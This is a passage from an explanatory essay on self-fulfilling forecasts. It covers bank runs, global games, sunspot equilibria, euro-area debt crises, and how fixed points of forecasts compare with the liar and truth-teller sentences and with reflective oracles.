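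Merton also ended his story with deposit insurance. He reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the federal government began insuring deposits, the average fell to 28 a year. We would expect such a drop if insurance had removed the worse of two fixed points, but Congress passed other banking laws in the same period, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of insurance.

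### Can private information leave only one outcome?

Diamond and Dybvig's depositors all know exactly what the bank's assets will yield, and many economists attribute the two outcomes to that assumption. The argument began with van Damme and Carlsson's *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In what they call a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. They proved that with two players who have two actions each, as the errors become very small, step-by-step reasoning leaves only one outcome, even where players who knew the payoffs exactly could have settled on either of two. If the players' positions are symmetrical, each chooses the action she would prefer if she thought the other equally likely to take either action.

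Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, apply this idea to a simplified bank. Let r measure the return on the bank's investments, and let w be the share of patient depositors who withdraw. A patient depositor gets 0 from withdrawing and r − w from waiting. If r is below 0, she should withdraw even if all the others wait. If r is above 1, she should wait even if all the others withdraw. If everyone knows that r is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody would gain by acting differently on her own. In one, all the patient depositors wait, and in the other, they all withdraw.

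Now suppose that each depositor has only her own estimate of r. She knows that the others' estimates are probably close to hers, scattered around it with a standard deviation of, say, 0.01. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 withdraws, whatever she expects the others to do.
2. Consider someone whose estimate is 0.01. If r were common knowledge at that value, she could safely wait as long as everyone else did. But she thinks that about 16 per cent of the others have estimates below 0, and she knows that they will withdraw. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.01 − 0.16 to her, so she withdraws too.
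3. The same calculation applies to everyone whose estimate is below about 0.02. Once all of them are sure to withdraw, people with estimates up to about 0.04 have to reckon with that and withdraw as well, and then people with estimates up to about 0.05.
4. The boundary keeps rising until it reaches 1/2. Someone with that estimate expects half of the others to have lower estimates and to withdraw, so waiting is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, the same as withdrawing.
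5. The same reasoning works downward from 1. Anyone with an estimate above 1 waits, so someone with an estimate of 0.99 expects at least 16 per cent of the others to wait, and waits too. This boundary falls until it also reaches 1/2.

Only one pattern of behaviour survives, in which patient depositors withdraw if their estimates are below 1/2 and wait if they are above. The state of the bank's investments now determines whether there is a run. But when r is between 0 and 1/2, the run is still a panic, because the depositors would all have done better if all had waited.

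The argument assumes a great deal about how people reason. In this example, the lower boundary takes more than fifty rounds to reach 0.4, and in each round depositors must rely on the others having completed the previous one. The argument also requires cases at both ends in which people would act the same way whatever the others did. The bank need not be in either condition, but depositors must think it could be, or the reasoning cannot start.

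A further assumption is that depositors' private information is precise compared with what they all know in common. Morris and Shin represent the common information by an average value m that everyone expects r to have before seeing any private evidence. The threshold t, below which people withdraw, then has to satisfy

t = Φ(√γ (t − m)), where γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β are the precisions of the public and private information (precision is 1 divided by the variance). The right-hand side is the share of withdrawals that a depositor at the threshold expects. The threshold is therefore a fixed point. The slope condition for forecasts also applies to it, so it must be unique if γ is at most 2π.

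Suppose m is 1/2 and private estimates have a standard error of 0.1. If the public information has a standard deviation of 0.2, γ is about 3.5 and there is one threshold, at 1/2. If the public information is as accurate as the private estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.1, γ is about 67 and there are three thresholds, at almost 0, 1/2 and almost 1. Almost nobody runs on a bank that could survive when the threshold is near 0, but almost everybody does when it is near 1. A precise public signal therefore restores the two outcomes that errors in the private estimates had removed.

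Even where there is only one threshold, public news matters more than its content would justify, because each depositor learns from it about both the bank and what the others believe. Morris and Shin predict that if two banks' assets turn out equally good, more depositors will run on the one that had looked worse in public.

Their model leaves out a feature of real runs: once a bank is certain to run out of money, each further person in the queue makes the next one less likely to be paid, so the incentive to join weakens. In Diamond's example, the incentive is strongest when about 78 of the 100 people withdraw. In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner proved that there is still a single threshold if the errors in private information are uniformly distributed. They also found that the threshold rises with the amount the bank promises to people who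 withdraw early. A bank that offers more protection against sudden needs therefore has more runs, and the best contract offers less protection than Diamond and Dybvig's did.

Markets may produce public signals that undo these results. In a comment published with Morris and Shin's paper, Andrew Atkeson imagines a crowd in which each person would riot if enough others did to overwhelm the police. If people could also watch the price of an asset whose value depended on the damage, they might all be able to infer from it whether the riot would succeed, without relying on private estimates. Angeletos and Werning analyse a model with such a market in *Crises and Prices*. The price pools what individuals know, so it becomes more accurate as their private information does. They found that there is always more than one equilibrium when the errors are small, whereas the earlier theory predicted only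 one in that case.

A trusted public forecast is also a public signal. Suppose r is 0.6. If depositors all believe a forecast that everyone else will withdraw, waiting is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to each of them, so they withdraw and the forecast comes true. If they all believe a forecast that no patient depositor will withdraw, the patient ones wait and that forecast comes true. Global games can explain what depositors would do without a public forecast, but they don't reduce the number of forecasts that would be correct if depositors believed them.

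### How often do runs ruin sound banks?

Both forecasts can be correct only for banks in a middle range, and Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, give a simple way to calculate its width. Take a bank that owes its depositors 100 and has 10 in cash and the rest in loans. It is solvent if the loans will eventually bring in at least 90. Suppose that a run would force it to close and that closure would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. After a run, it could pay everyone only if the loans had been worth at least 112.5, since four-fifths of 112.5 is 90. If the loans are worth between 90 and 112.5, the bank will survive if depositors expect it to and fail if they don't. Below 90 it is insolvent whatever they expect, and above 112.5 it can pay everyone even after a run.

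The range shrinks if a bank can respond to a run without closing for good. Suppose it can close temporarily, have examiners certify that it is solvent, and reopen, at a cost of 2 per cent of the loans' value. The upper limit then falls from 112.5 to about 91.8, and almost every solvent bank can survive a run.

In an earlier study, *Failing Banks*, the same economists (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) asked how many failed banks had been in that range. They collected the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Runs were common before federal deposit insurance, when failing banks lost an average of 13 per cent of their deposits just before they closed, compared with 2 per cent after insurance began. Simple accounting figures were enough to predict many of the failures. Given one pre-insurance bank that failed within a year and one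 that did not, a model based on these figures would rate the failing bank as riskier 86 per cent of the time. Failures with runs were as predictable as failures without them, which would not have been possible if the runs had been arbitrary jumps from one equilibrium to another.

This is strong evidence against random runs as a cause of bank failure, but not against runs in general. Goldstein and Pauzner's theory also predicts runs on weak banks, including some that would have survived if depositors had waited. To test for such cases, Correia and colleagues looked at how much receivers recovered from failed banks' assets. The average was 52 per cent of book value, which suggests that most of the banks were insolvent before any run.

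Runs on weak but solvent banks could account for less than 8 per cent of failures before deposit insurance if closing a bank destroyed none of its value. If closure destroyed 20 per cent of a bank's value, the share rises to 22 per cent. The economists regard both assumptions as extreme. The officials who examined failed banks at the time blamed runs or lack of cash for fewer than 2 per cent of the failures they classified.

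Data on failures leave out every run that a bank survived. For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia and colleagues therefore used language models to search historical newspapers, and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Most of these runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 per cent of those that had a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after one. Newspapers reported that surviving banks paid out what people asked for, borrowed from other banks or received new money from their owners. In 28 per cent of the runs that did not lead to failure, the bank suspended payments for a time.

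They also looked for runs that, like the one in Merton's story, began with misinformation or confusion and had nothing to do with the condition of the bank or the economy. They found 53 such runs on national banks. About six of the banks (11 per cent) failed, and those were weak or fraudulent. The sample is small, but it bears more directly on self-fulfilling forecasts than the larger data sets do. A bank had two correct forecasts only if the other forecast would also have come true had depositors believed it, and we can't learn that from a bank that failed for other reasons. In these 53 runs, depositors acted on a groundless fear, and the bank usually survived.

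The result also separates two predictions that are the same in the Diamond–Dybvig model. At a strong bank, the prediction that depositors will rush to withdraw could be self-fulfilling, since people may join a queue because they see others in it. The prediction that the bank will fail usually was not, because the bank had ways to survive a run. Merton's bank was sound and still failed, which seems to have been rare even before deposit insurance.

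In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after a very fast run, and many people took this as evidence that panic can still destroy a bank. Correia and colleagues cite several studies which found that the banks most exposed to changes in interest rates suffered most that month. Rising rates reduce the value of bonds and loans that pay a fixed rate, so depositors had a reason to worry about these banks. This pattern fits both the view that losses caused the failures and a threshold theory in which losses made depositors afraid that others would withdraw. Finding that the weaker banks had runs does not show whether those banks would have survived without them.

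In a laboratory, experimenters can fix the bank's assets and tell every depositor what they are. The 2013 study by Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*, varied how many patient depositors have to wait before waiting pays more than withdrawing. In Diamond's example, that number is 44 of the 75. When the requirement was low, groups stayed close to the outcome without a run or converged to it. When it was high, they converged to a run. At intermediate levels, different groups reached different outcomes under the same rules, and a group's earlier experience had a lasting effect on its later choices. Some groups switched from one outcome to the other.

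This experiment is closer to the model than any historical bank run, because no hidden weakness in the bank can explain why one group ran and another did not. But outside that middle range, subjects reliably ended up at the same equilibrium, even though two existed in theory. People may not come to believe a forecast without being told it, even if it would be correct if everyone believed it.

Other experiments suggest that uncertainty about the other depositors matters more than the model implies. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that runs were rare when subjects knew how many people would be forced to withdraw, but frequent when that number was random. *Panic bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, 2018) found that subjects who saw others withdraw tended to do the same, even when in theory they had no reason to.

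## Sunspots and forecasts that move markets

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not explain why depositors would expect a run on one day and not on another. In their 1983 paper, they suggested that the cause could be anything all depositors observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast or even sunspots. The mention of sunspots was a joke about the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain booms and slumps by the sunspot cycle, which he thought affected harvests. Economists now call an event a sunspot if it does not affect resources, tastes or technology but changes outcomes because people expect it to.

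Cass and Shell (1983) made the idea precise in *Do Sunspots Matter?*. They call an event extrinsic if it doesn't affect an economy's fundamentals, meaning what people own, want and can produce. Sunspots "matter" if at least one person's consumption depends on an extrinsic event, and an equilibrium in which they matter is a sunspot equilibrium. Everyone in it acts rationally, doing as well as possible given what the others do, and has correct expectations about prices.

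Costas Azariadis had shown in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981) that an economy can keep rising and falling with a sunspot for ever, even though its fundamentals never change. He used a model of overlapping generations in which people choose how much to work, as Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium*.

### A coin that everyone sees

Suppose ten people each have 1 in a bank. Anyone who withdraws today gets 1.54, or an equal share of the bank's 10 if it can't pay everyone that much. The bank doubles whatever is left and divides it among the people who waited. Unlike in Diamond and Dybvig's model, none of the ten needs the money early. If all ten wait, each gets 2, and if all ten withdraw, each gets 1. Both are equilibria, because a person who withdrew alone would get 1.54 instead of 2, and a person who waited alone would get nothing instead of 1.

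Now suppose that someone tosses a coin in public every morning, and that everyone believes the others will wait on heads and withdraw on tails. One depositor is considering whether to go along with this. Her choices have these results:

| Her policy | Heads (the others wait) | Tails (the others withdraw) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Always wait | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
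| Always withdraw | 1.54 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Do the opposite | 1.54 | 0 | 0.77 |

She does best by following the coin, and so does everyone else, so the shared belief is correct. All ten would be better off if they ignored the coin and always waited, but none of them can gain by being the only one to ignore it.

The bank has the same money and earns the same return whether the coin lands heads or tails. But a depositor doesn't know what the other nine will do, and she can use the coin to predict it only because they are watching it for the same reason. If she learned that they had stopped paying attention to the coin, she should stop too.

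The coin also increases the number of equilibria in which all ten people do the same thing from two to four. They can always wait, always withdraw, run only on heads, or run only on tails. The coin determines what happens each morning only once people share a belief about what it means, and the model doesn't explain where that belief comes from. Selecting a fixed point now means selecting a convention for responding to the coin, rather than selecting an outcome directly.

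A published forecast can coordinate depositors as the coin does, and they need no separate convention because its words state which outcome to expect. Suppose a forecaster tosses the coin in private and announces "Nearly everyone will wait" on heads and "Nearly everyone will withdraw" on tails. If depositors believe her, they act as she predicts, and she is right every morning. Anyone who checked her record would conclude she understood the bank well, although she might know nothing about it.

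### When a coin can't matter

Cass and Shell also proved that sunspots cannot matter in some economies. Suppose two people share ten loaves, and a coin toss would decide which of them gets eight and which gets two. If both dislike risk and agree that the coin is fair, each would rather have five loaves for certain, so they will agree to an even split before the toss if they can.

The proof generalises the example. If an allocation depends on the coin, each person could instead receive the average of what he would have received. This is feasible, because the total is the same whichever way the coin lands, and everyone whose share had varied prefers it. But in an economy with competitive markets for everything, including insurance against the coin, no such improvement is possible in equilibrium. So the original allocation was not an equilibrium.

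The result requires people to agree on the probabilities, since otherwise they will bet against each other and the coin will matter. Everyone must also be able to trade before the toss. Cass and Shell point out that this is impossible in any economy that outlasts its members, because nobody can buy insurance against something that happened before he was born. The theorem doesn't apply to the ten depositors either, because a run reduces the total they receive from 20 to 10, so no trade among them could give each person the average payoff on both heads and tails.

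Cass and Shell show that if nobody can trade before the coin toss, a sunspot equilibrium exists exactly when there are at least two ordinary equilibria to randomize between. This no longer holds when some people can trade before the toss and others can't. Cass and Shell constructed an economy that has only one equilibrium if everyone ignores sunspots, but has another in which sunspots matter. Shell adds that most sunspot equilibria are not simple lotteries over ordinary ones. So a forecaster who finds only one fixed point in a market without public signals can't be sure there will still be only one once people have a signal to watch.

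Sunspots also give the run a probability, which the bank-run model lacked. Shell reports that he and James Peck proved in 2003 that depositors may knowingly accept a bank at which an extrinsic event sometimes sets off a run. The best available contract allows runs if the event is unlikely enough and prevents them if it is likely.

### Random forecasts in the laboratory

These results show only that people could coordinate on an irrelevant signal. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported the first direct evidence that they sometimes do. Their markets had five buyers and five sellers, each with two units to trade. The goods' values to buyers and costs to sellers were high if the price reached 150 and low otherwise. Traders who expected a high price therefore had reason to bid high, and those bids produced a high price. Expectations of a low price were self-fulfilling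 in the same way. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one.

Before each trading period, the experimenters tossed a coin in front of everyone and announced "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low", depending on the result. The price followed the forecast every time when traders submitted sealed bids all at once, but only occasionally when they could see one another's bids and offers during trading. Duffy and Fisher's explanation is that traders who preferred the other price could then try to push the market towards it, and the rest could see this happening.

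The wording was essential. When the announcements were "sunshine" and "rain" instead of "high" and "low", prices stopped following them, even with sealed bids. The coin was as public and random as before, but traders could no longer tell from the announcement which price to expect. This supports the idea that a forecast has an advantage over other sunspots, because it states which outcome to expect.

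People also have to hear the same forecast. *The Power of Sunspots*, an experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), used pairs of people who each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were, so any number would do if both chose it. Without a signal, pairs settled on 50. When both saw the same public signal, randomly either 0 or 100, they chose that number. Adding private signals, which could differ between the two people, weakened the public signal's effect.

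*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) reports the closest laboratory test of a self-fulfilling forecast. Groups of ten played the bank game described above, and the experimenters varied how many people had to wait before waiting paid more than withdrawing. In each period everyone saw one of two forecasts, that at least a certain number of people would withdraw or that at most that number would. Waiting and withdrawing always paid the same at that number, so each forecast amounted to advice to withdraw or to wait. The instructions said that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants what would happen. Participants played six practice periods, in which the experimenters had fixed the withdrawals in advance to match the forecasts, and then 50 periods for money.

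When only 20 per cent of the group had to wait, people ignored the forecasts and almost nobody withdrew. Withdrawals averaged 0.21 out of ten after a low forecast and 0.26 after a high one. When 90 per cent had to wait, almost everyone withdrew, with averages of 8.09 after a low forecast and 8.78 after a high one. But when 70 per cent had to wait, four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout the session. In those groups, withdrawals averaged between 0.36 and 2.14 after low forecasts and between 7.79 and 8.54 after high ones. The other two groups followed them for the first 20 to 26 periods and then settled into a permanent run.

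All three versions of the game have the same two equilibria and sunspot equilibria, so the number of correct forecasts cannot explain the difference. Arifovic and Jiang attribute it to uncertainty about the other players. At 20 and 90 per cent, participants could guess what the others would do and did not need a signal. This fits the earlier experiments without forecasts, in which groups behaved alike at the extremes and differed in the middle. In the four groups that followed the forecasts, between 78 and 96 per cent of individual choices matched the announcement, even though the forecasts were picked at random.

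A later experiment, *Ten Isn't Large!* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020), casts doubt on how general this is. It linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and put 1,246 people in groups of either ten or 78 to 90. Some groups played the version of the game in which 70 per cent have to wait, and others played an easier one in which half do. All ten groups in the easier version, large and small, ended up waiting, but all eight large groups in the harder version ended in a run. One of those eight followed the forecasts until period 39, when the forecast was for few withdrawals but too few people switched back to waiting.

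Results varied more among the small groups playing the harder version. Of twelve groups, five ended in a run, five ended up waiting and two were still following the forecasts at the end. Both of those were among the six groups whose forecasts were each independent of the previous one. The other six had the same payoffs and group size as the 2014 experiment, and forecasts that tended to persist, as they did there. None of these six was still following the forecasts at the end, compared with four out of six in the 2014 experiment. With so few groups, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

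In theory, there is no reason for 80 people to behave differently from ten. But someone in a large group has more people to be unsure about, and participants' answers to a questionnaire after the experiment supported this explanation. This suggests that a forecast everyone knows to be random would have little effect in a real market, which has far more than 80 participants. The experiments provide less evidence about a forecaster whom people trust. Participants would have had a much better reason to follow the announcements, and to expect others to do so, if they had believed that the announcements came from someone who could predict the group's behaviour.

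### Government debt in the euro area

Outside a laboratory, nobody can hold the fundamentals fixed and change only the forecast. Arifovic and Jiang note that researchers usually estimate how much of a crisis the fundamentals explain and take a large unexplained remainder as evidence that something else contributed. In the much-studied euro area debt crisis of 2010 to 2012, a forecast could plausibly have affected the fundamentals themselves.

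Governments rarely pay off their debts. They borrow again to repay old bonds, and if lenders expect a default, they demand a higher interest rate, which makes the new debt harder to repay. An invented example shows how this can produce several correct forecasts. A government has to borrow 100 for a year. Lenders can earn 2 per cent elsewhere, so they insist on getting back 102 on average, and they know that they will recover only 50 if the government defaults. If they believe that it will default with probability p, the repayment they demand is

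(102 − 50p) / (1 − p)

Next year will be good with probability 0.8 and poor with probability 0.2. The government can repay up to 130 in a good year and up to 108 in a poor one. If lenders believe the announced forecast, these are the results:

| Announced probability of default | Repayment demanded | Resulting probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 0% |
| 10% | 107.8 | 0% |
| 20% | 115 | 20% |
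| 30% | 124.3 | 20% |
| 40% | 136.7 | 100% |
| 100% | nobody lends | 100% |

Forecasts of 0, 20 and 100 per cent are all correct. At 20 per cent, lenders charge 15 per cent interest, which the government can pay in a good year but not in a poor one. At 100 per cent, no interest rate is high enough to attract lenders, so the government can't repay its old bonds. All three fixed points are stable. The basin of 0 per cent runs up to about 10 per cent, and the basin of 20 per cent runs from there to 35 per cent.

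A central bank can remove the two worse forecasts by promising to buy as many of the new bonds as necessary, on terms that keep the repayment at or below 105, which the government could pay even in a poor year. If lenders believe the promise, it works like deposit insurance, and the central bank never has to buy any bonds.

If the government could repay only 100 in a poor year, instead of 108, it would default in a poor year even if lenders charged just 2 per cent. A forecast of 0 per cent would no longer be correct, and the best correct forecast would be 20 per cent. Someone who saw lenders charging 15 per cent could not tell whether the government could repay 108 or only 100. The stronger government would default in a poor year only because lenders' fear of default had raised its interest rate, but no announcement could prevent the weaker one from defaulting. If a central bank held the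 weaker government's repayment to 105, lenders would get back an average of only 94 for every 100 lent, so they would leave the lending to the central bank, which would bear the loss.

Economists disagree about which of these governments Spain, Italy and the other troubled borrowers resembled. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argued in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* (2013) that joining the euro had exposed its members to self-fulfilling crises. When a country borrows in its own currency, its central bank can always create money to pay bondholders. Members of the euro had given up that power, and it was unclear whether the European Central Bank would use it for them.

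De Grauwe and Ji tested this by comparing euro members with countries that had their own currencies. They estimated how well debt and other fundamentals explained each government's spread, the extra interest it paid compared with a safe borrower. Much of the rise in spreads in the weaker euro countries in 2010 and 2011 was a shift over time that their debt figures did not explain, which De Grauwe and Ji interpreted as a change in market sentiment. Investors were not similarly alarmed about countries with their own currencies, even though some had debts that were just as high and rising.

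In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, said that it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced a programme, with no limit set in advance, for buying the short-term bonds of governments that accepted conditions on their policies. Spreads fell sharply, although the bank bought no bonds under the programme. In a second article, *Panic-driven austerity in the Eurozone and its implications* (2013), De Grauwe and Ji found that spreads had fallen most where they had been highest, while debt continued to rise relative to national income.

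We would expect these facts if the announcement had removed a bad fixed point, but they don't rule out the alternative. The shift over time that De Grauwe and Ji call sentiment includes everything their fundamentals leave out. Investors were also learning about the losses of Irish and Spanish banks, how slowly the weaker economies would grow, and how much European governments would do for one another. Joshua Aizenman, Michael Hutchison and Yothin Jinjarak also found in 2013 that markets had charged the weaker euro countries more than their public finances seemed to justify, but they suggested that investors might have been pricing in a deterioration they expected.

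The fall in spreads is ambiguous as well. A guarantee lowers interest rates whether lenders had feared that other lenders would panic or that the government really couldn't pay, because somebody else now stands behind the debt. Either way, it should lower rates most where they were highest. The continued rise in debt is better evidence, since it rules out the simplest rival explanation, that governments had put their finances in order. It doesn't rule out that investors expected the central bank to take the losses if a government defaulted.

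Greece restructured its debt in March 2012, and its private bondholders lost more than half the face value of their bonds, so it is hard to believe that a forecast of full repayment would have come true there. The argument for several correct forecasts is stronger for Spain and Italy, which kept borrowing from private lenders, at high rates before the announcement and much lower rates after it. But that argument still depends on what would have happened if lenders had remained afraid.

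Forecasts and warnings by public figures seem to have affected spreads too. Arifovic and Jiang cite a study by Gade and colleagues of political statements made between January 2009 and October 2011. Spreads for Greece, Ireland and Portugal tended to be lower when the statements contained more positive words and higher when they contained more negative ones. This is weaker evidence of a sunspot than it looks, because politicians were also deciding whether to rescue these countries, and their statements contained information about that decision.

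Share markets also reacted strongly. Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop (2012) point out in *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics* that a standard measure of expected swings in American share prices tripled in May 2010 and again in August 2011, both times in connection with the European crisis. In their theory, beliefs about risk can jump because the jump is self-fulfilling. The theory shows how such a panic could occur without an equally large change in fundamentals, but it doesn't show that these two panics did.

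### Moving a price and making a forecast true

When a well-known investor makes a prediction and prices move, people often call the prediction self-fulfilling. But a forecast can push a price in the predicted direction without coming true. Suppose that a share sells for 100, and that every 10 a famous investor adds to her forecast of next week's price attracts enough buyers to add 3 to that price. If she forecasts p, the price will be

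f(p) = 70 + 0.3p

A forecast of 120 raises the price to 106. Her followers may feel that the rise is proving her right, but her forecast is 14 too high. The only correct forecast is 100, which leaves the price where it was.

She needs only a response function with a positive slope to move the price in the predicted direction. For several forecasts to be correct, the slope must be at least 1 somewhere, so that raising her forecast by 10 raises the price by at least 10. Few investors have that much influence over a large company's shares, at least for longer than it takes other traders to notice that the company's earnings don't justify the price.

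The price can respond that strongly if the company's survival depends on it. Suppose a company will run out of cash unless it sells new shares. If investors expect each share to be worth 30, they buy the new ones, the company finishes its project and the shares are worth 30. If they expect 5, nobody buys, the company closes and selling its equipment brings in 5 a share. As with government debt, either forecast would be correct, because the people who hear it also decide whether to provide the money.

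Whether a forecast helps fulfil itself also depends on what it predicts. Suppose a share sells for 100 and will be worth 110 in a year whatever anyone says, a return of 10 per cent. A famous investor predicts a return of only 2 per cent, her followers sell, and the price falls to 95. Anyone who buys at that price will earn about 16 per cent. The sales would have helped fulfil a forecast of a lower price next week, but they moved the year's return further from the 2 per cent she predicted.

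When a prediction strongly influences people and then comes true, the opposite prediction might still have been wrong had it been made instead. On 26 June 2008, the American senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, could survive. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next eleven business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Arifovic and Jiang recall that people blamed the letter for the panic.

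Schumer's letter may well have determined when IndyMac failed. But the bank had made many risky mortgage loans shortly before house prices fell, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion, several times what depositors had withdrawn in those two weeks. If Schumer had instead announced that the bank was safe, and every depositor had believed him, IndyMac would probably still have failed, only later.

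## How far the likeness between forecast and sentence goes

To test a truth value for a sentence, one assumes it and works out what follows by the T-schema. To test a forecast, one assumes that people have heard it and works out what would happen. Both tests look for a value that comes back unchanged, which suggests these pairs:

| | Sentence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The T-schema leads from an assumed truth value to the one that follows | The response function leads from an announced forecast to the outcome that follows |
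| No fixed point | The liar, if every sentence must be true or false | The traffic forecast, which drivers always defeat |
| Several fixed points | The truth-teller, which can be true or false | The startup and bank-run forecasts |
| No answer | The sentence has no truth value | The forecaster says nothing |

Parts of this comparison come from existing work. Jiang classifies sentences by counting their fixed points, and economists have used fixed points to find correct forecasts since 1954. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) connects the two subjects by treating a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite as a version of the liar paradox. Heitzig's main text deals with forecasts that have several correct values but doesn't mention the truth-teller. The last two rows go beyond this work, so they need separate support.

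The last row is the weakest match. In Kripke's minimal fixed point, the truth-teller has no truth value. But if a forecaster says nothing, the startup will still succeed or fail, and in Heitzig's model the probability of success is then 0.4. A forecaster who takes that figure as her first forecast and keeps revising it gets 0.308, then 0.227, then 0.170, and approaches 0.1. Kripke's learner can't start this way, because no fact about the world gives her a first value for the truth-teller.

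### Every value, or only a few

If the truth-teller has probability p, then the claim that it is true also has probability p, because that claim is the truth-teller itself. Its response function is therefore the identity function, f(p) = p. Every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and the graph is the diagonal.

Forecasts that people tend to follow usually have separate fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and that readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If it publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

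f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

The only correct forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper prints 50 per cent, for example, the probability of a run is 47.6 per cent.

These two kinds of response function react differently to small changes. Suppose something lowers the probability of a run by one percentage point, whatever the newspaper prints. The three correct forecasts move to about 8, 65 and 87 per cent. If the response function were the identity, the same change would leave 0 as the only correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use this sensitivity in a proof that alters the identity function slightly so that only one chosen fixed point remains. For example, f(p) = 0.99p + 0.003 is never more than one percentage point from the identity, but its only fixed point is 0.3.

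A forecast can have exactly the truth-teller's response function, as in Palacio-Vera's population of "trackers", but only if everyone believes the forecaster completely and responds in full. The truth-teller's response function follows from its wording and doesn't depend on what anyone believes or does.

### What probabilities rescue

The liar has no consistent truth value if every sentence must be either true or false. If it can instead have a probability p of being true, that probability must satisfy p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2. Allowing probabilities therefore increases the liar's fixed points from none to one, and the truth-teller's from two to infinitely many.

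Forecasts show a similar asymmetry. In the traffic example, a jam has probability 0.8 if the forecast is below one half and 0.2 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. If people instead follow the forecast and the figures are reversed, the event has probability 0.2 if the forecast is below one half and 0.8 otherwise, so 0.2 and 0.8 are both correct forecasts.

These response functions jump because everyone changes behaviour at the same forecast. If people's thresholds are instead spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the traffic curve becomes f(p) = 2 − 3p in that range, and the other curve becomes f(p) = 3p − 1. Both curves now meet the diagonal at 1/2, so the traffic question has one correct forecast instead of none, and the other question has three instead of two.

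If the probability of an event depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast is correct, but there may be more than one. Asking for a probability therefore usually adds a third self-fulfilling answer between the original two instead of removing the choice between them.

Assigning the liar sentence a probability of one half helps less than it seems to. Such a probability would normally mean that the sentence is true in some possible cases and not in others. But the liar argument applies within each case, so the sentence can be neither true nor untrue in any of them. The traffic forecast doesn't have this problem, because there can be a jam on some days and none on others.

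Probabilities don't even give every liar-like sentence a formal solution. Consider "The probability of this sentence is less than one half", and suppose whoever assigns the probability knows what she has assigned. If she assigns less than one half, the sentence is true, so she should have assigned 1. If she assigns one half or more, it is false, so she should have assigned 0. The response function jumps at one half, as in the original traffic example, and no value is correct. Michael Caie and Catrin Campbell-Moore are among the philosophers who have studied sentences of this kind.

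The sentence "The probability of this sentence is at least one half" has two fixed points. It is false if a reasoner assigns it probability 0 and true if she assigns it probability 1. These values are separate, like the two correct forecasts in Diamond's bank example. So not every self-supporting sentence has the continuous range of fixed points that the plain truth-teller has.

### Programs that ask about themselves

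Fallenstein and colleagues found the same two patterns when they tried to describe players of a game as computer programs. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players were ordinary programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and chosen differently.

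Their solution is an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that programs can query about what other programs will do, including programs that query the same device. Each query is about whether the probability that a certain program outputs 1 is greater than some number. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may answer at random.

A program can ask an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were above one half, the program would output 1 less than half of the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, and x would be 0. If x were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and x would be 1. Only x = 1/2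 is consistent, and the program then outputs 1 half of the time.

Suppose the program instead does what the oracle predicts, and let x be the probability that it outputs 1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 1, so yes was the right answer. The oracle can equally well always answer no. It can also answer yes or no with equal chances, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore allows x to be 0, 1/2 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists, but their definition doesn't determine which of these answers it gives.

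The choice of oracle also determines how some games turn out. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that if each player uses a reflective oracle to find the action with the best expected result, the players will be in a Nash equilibrium, the same kind of equilibrium as in the bank-run models. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

For example, two approaching drivers each choose to keep left or right, and each gets 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Each driver in effect asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep right. Three sets of answers are consistent. One leads both drivers to keep right, one leads both to keep left, and one leads each to choose at random with equal chances. The programs are the same in all three cases, so someone who had read them would still not know which side the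 drivers would choose. By contrast, Matching Pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, so every reflective oracle leads to the same behaviour.

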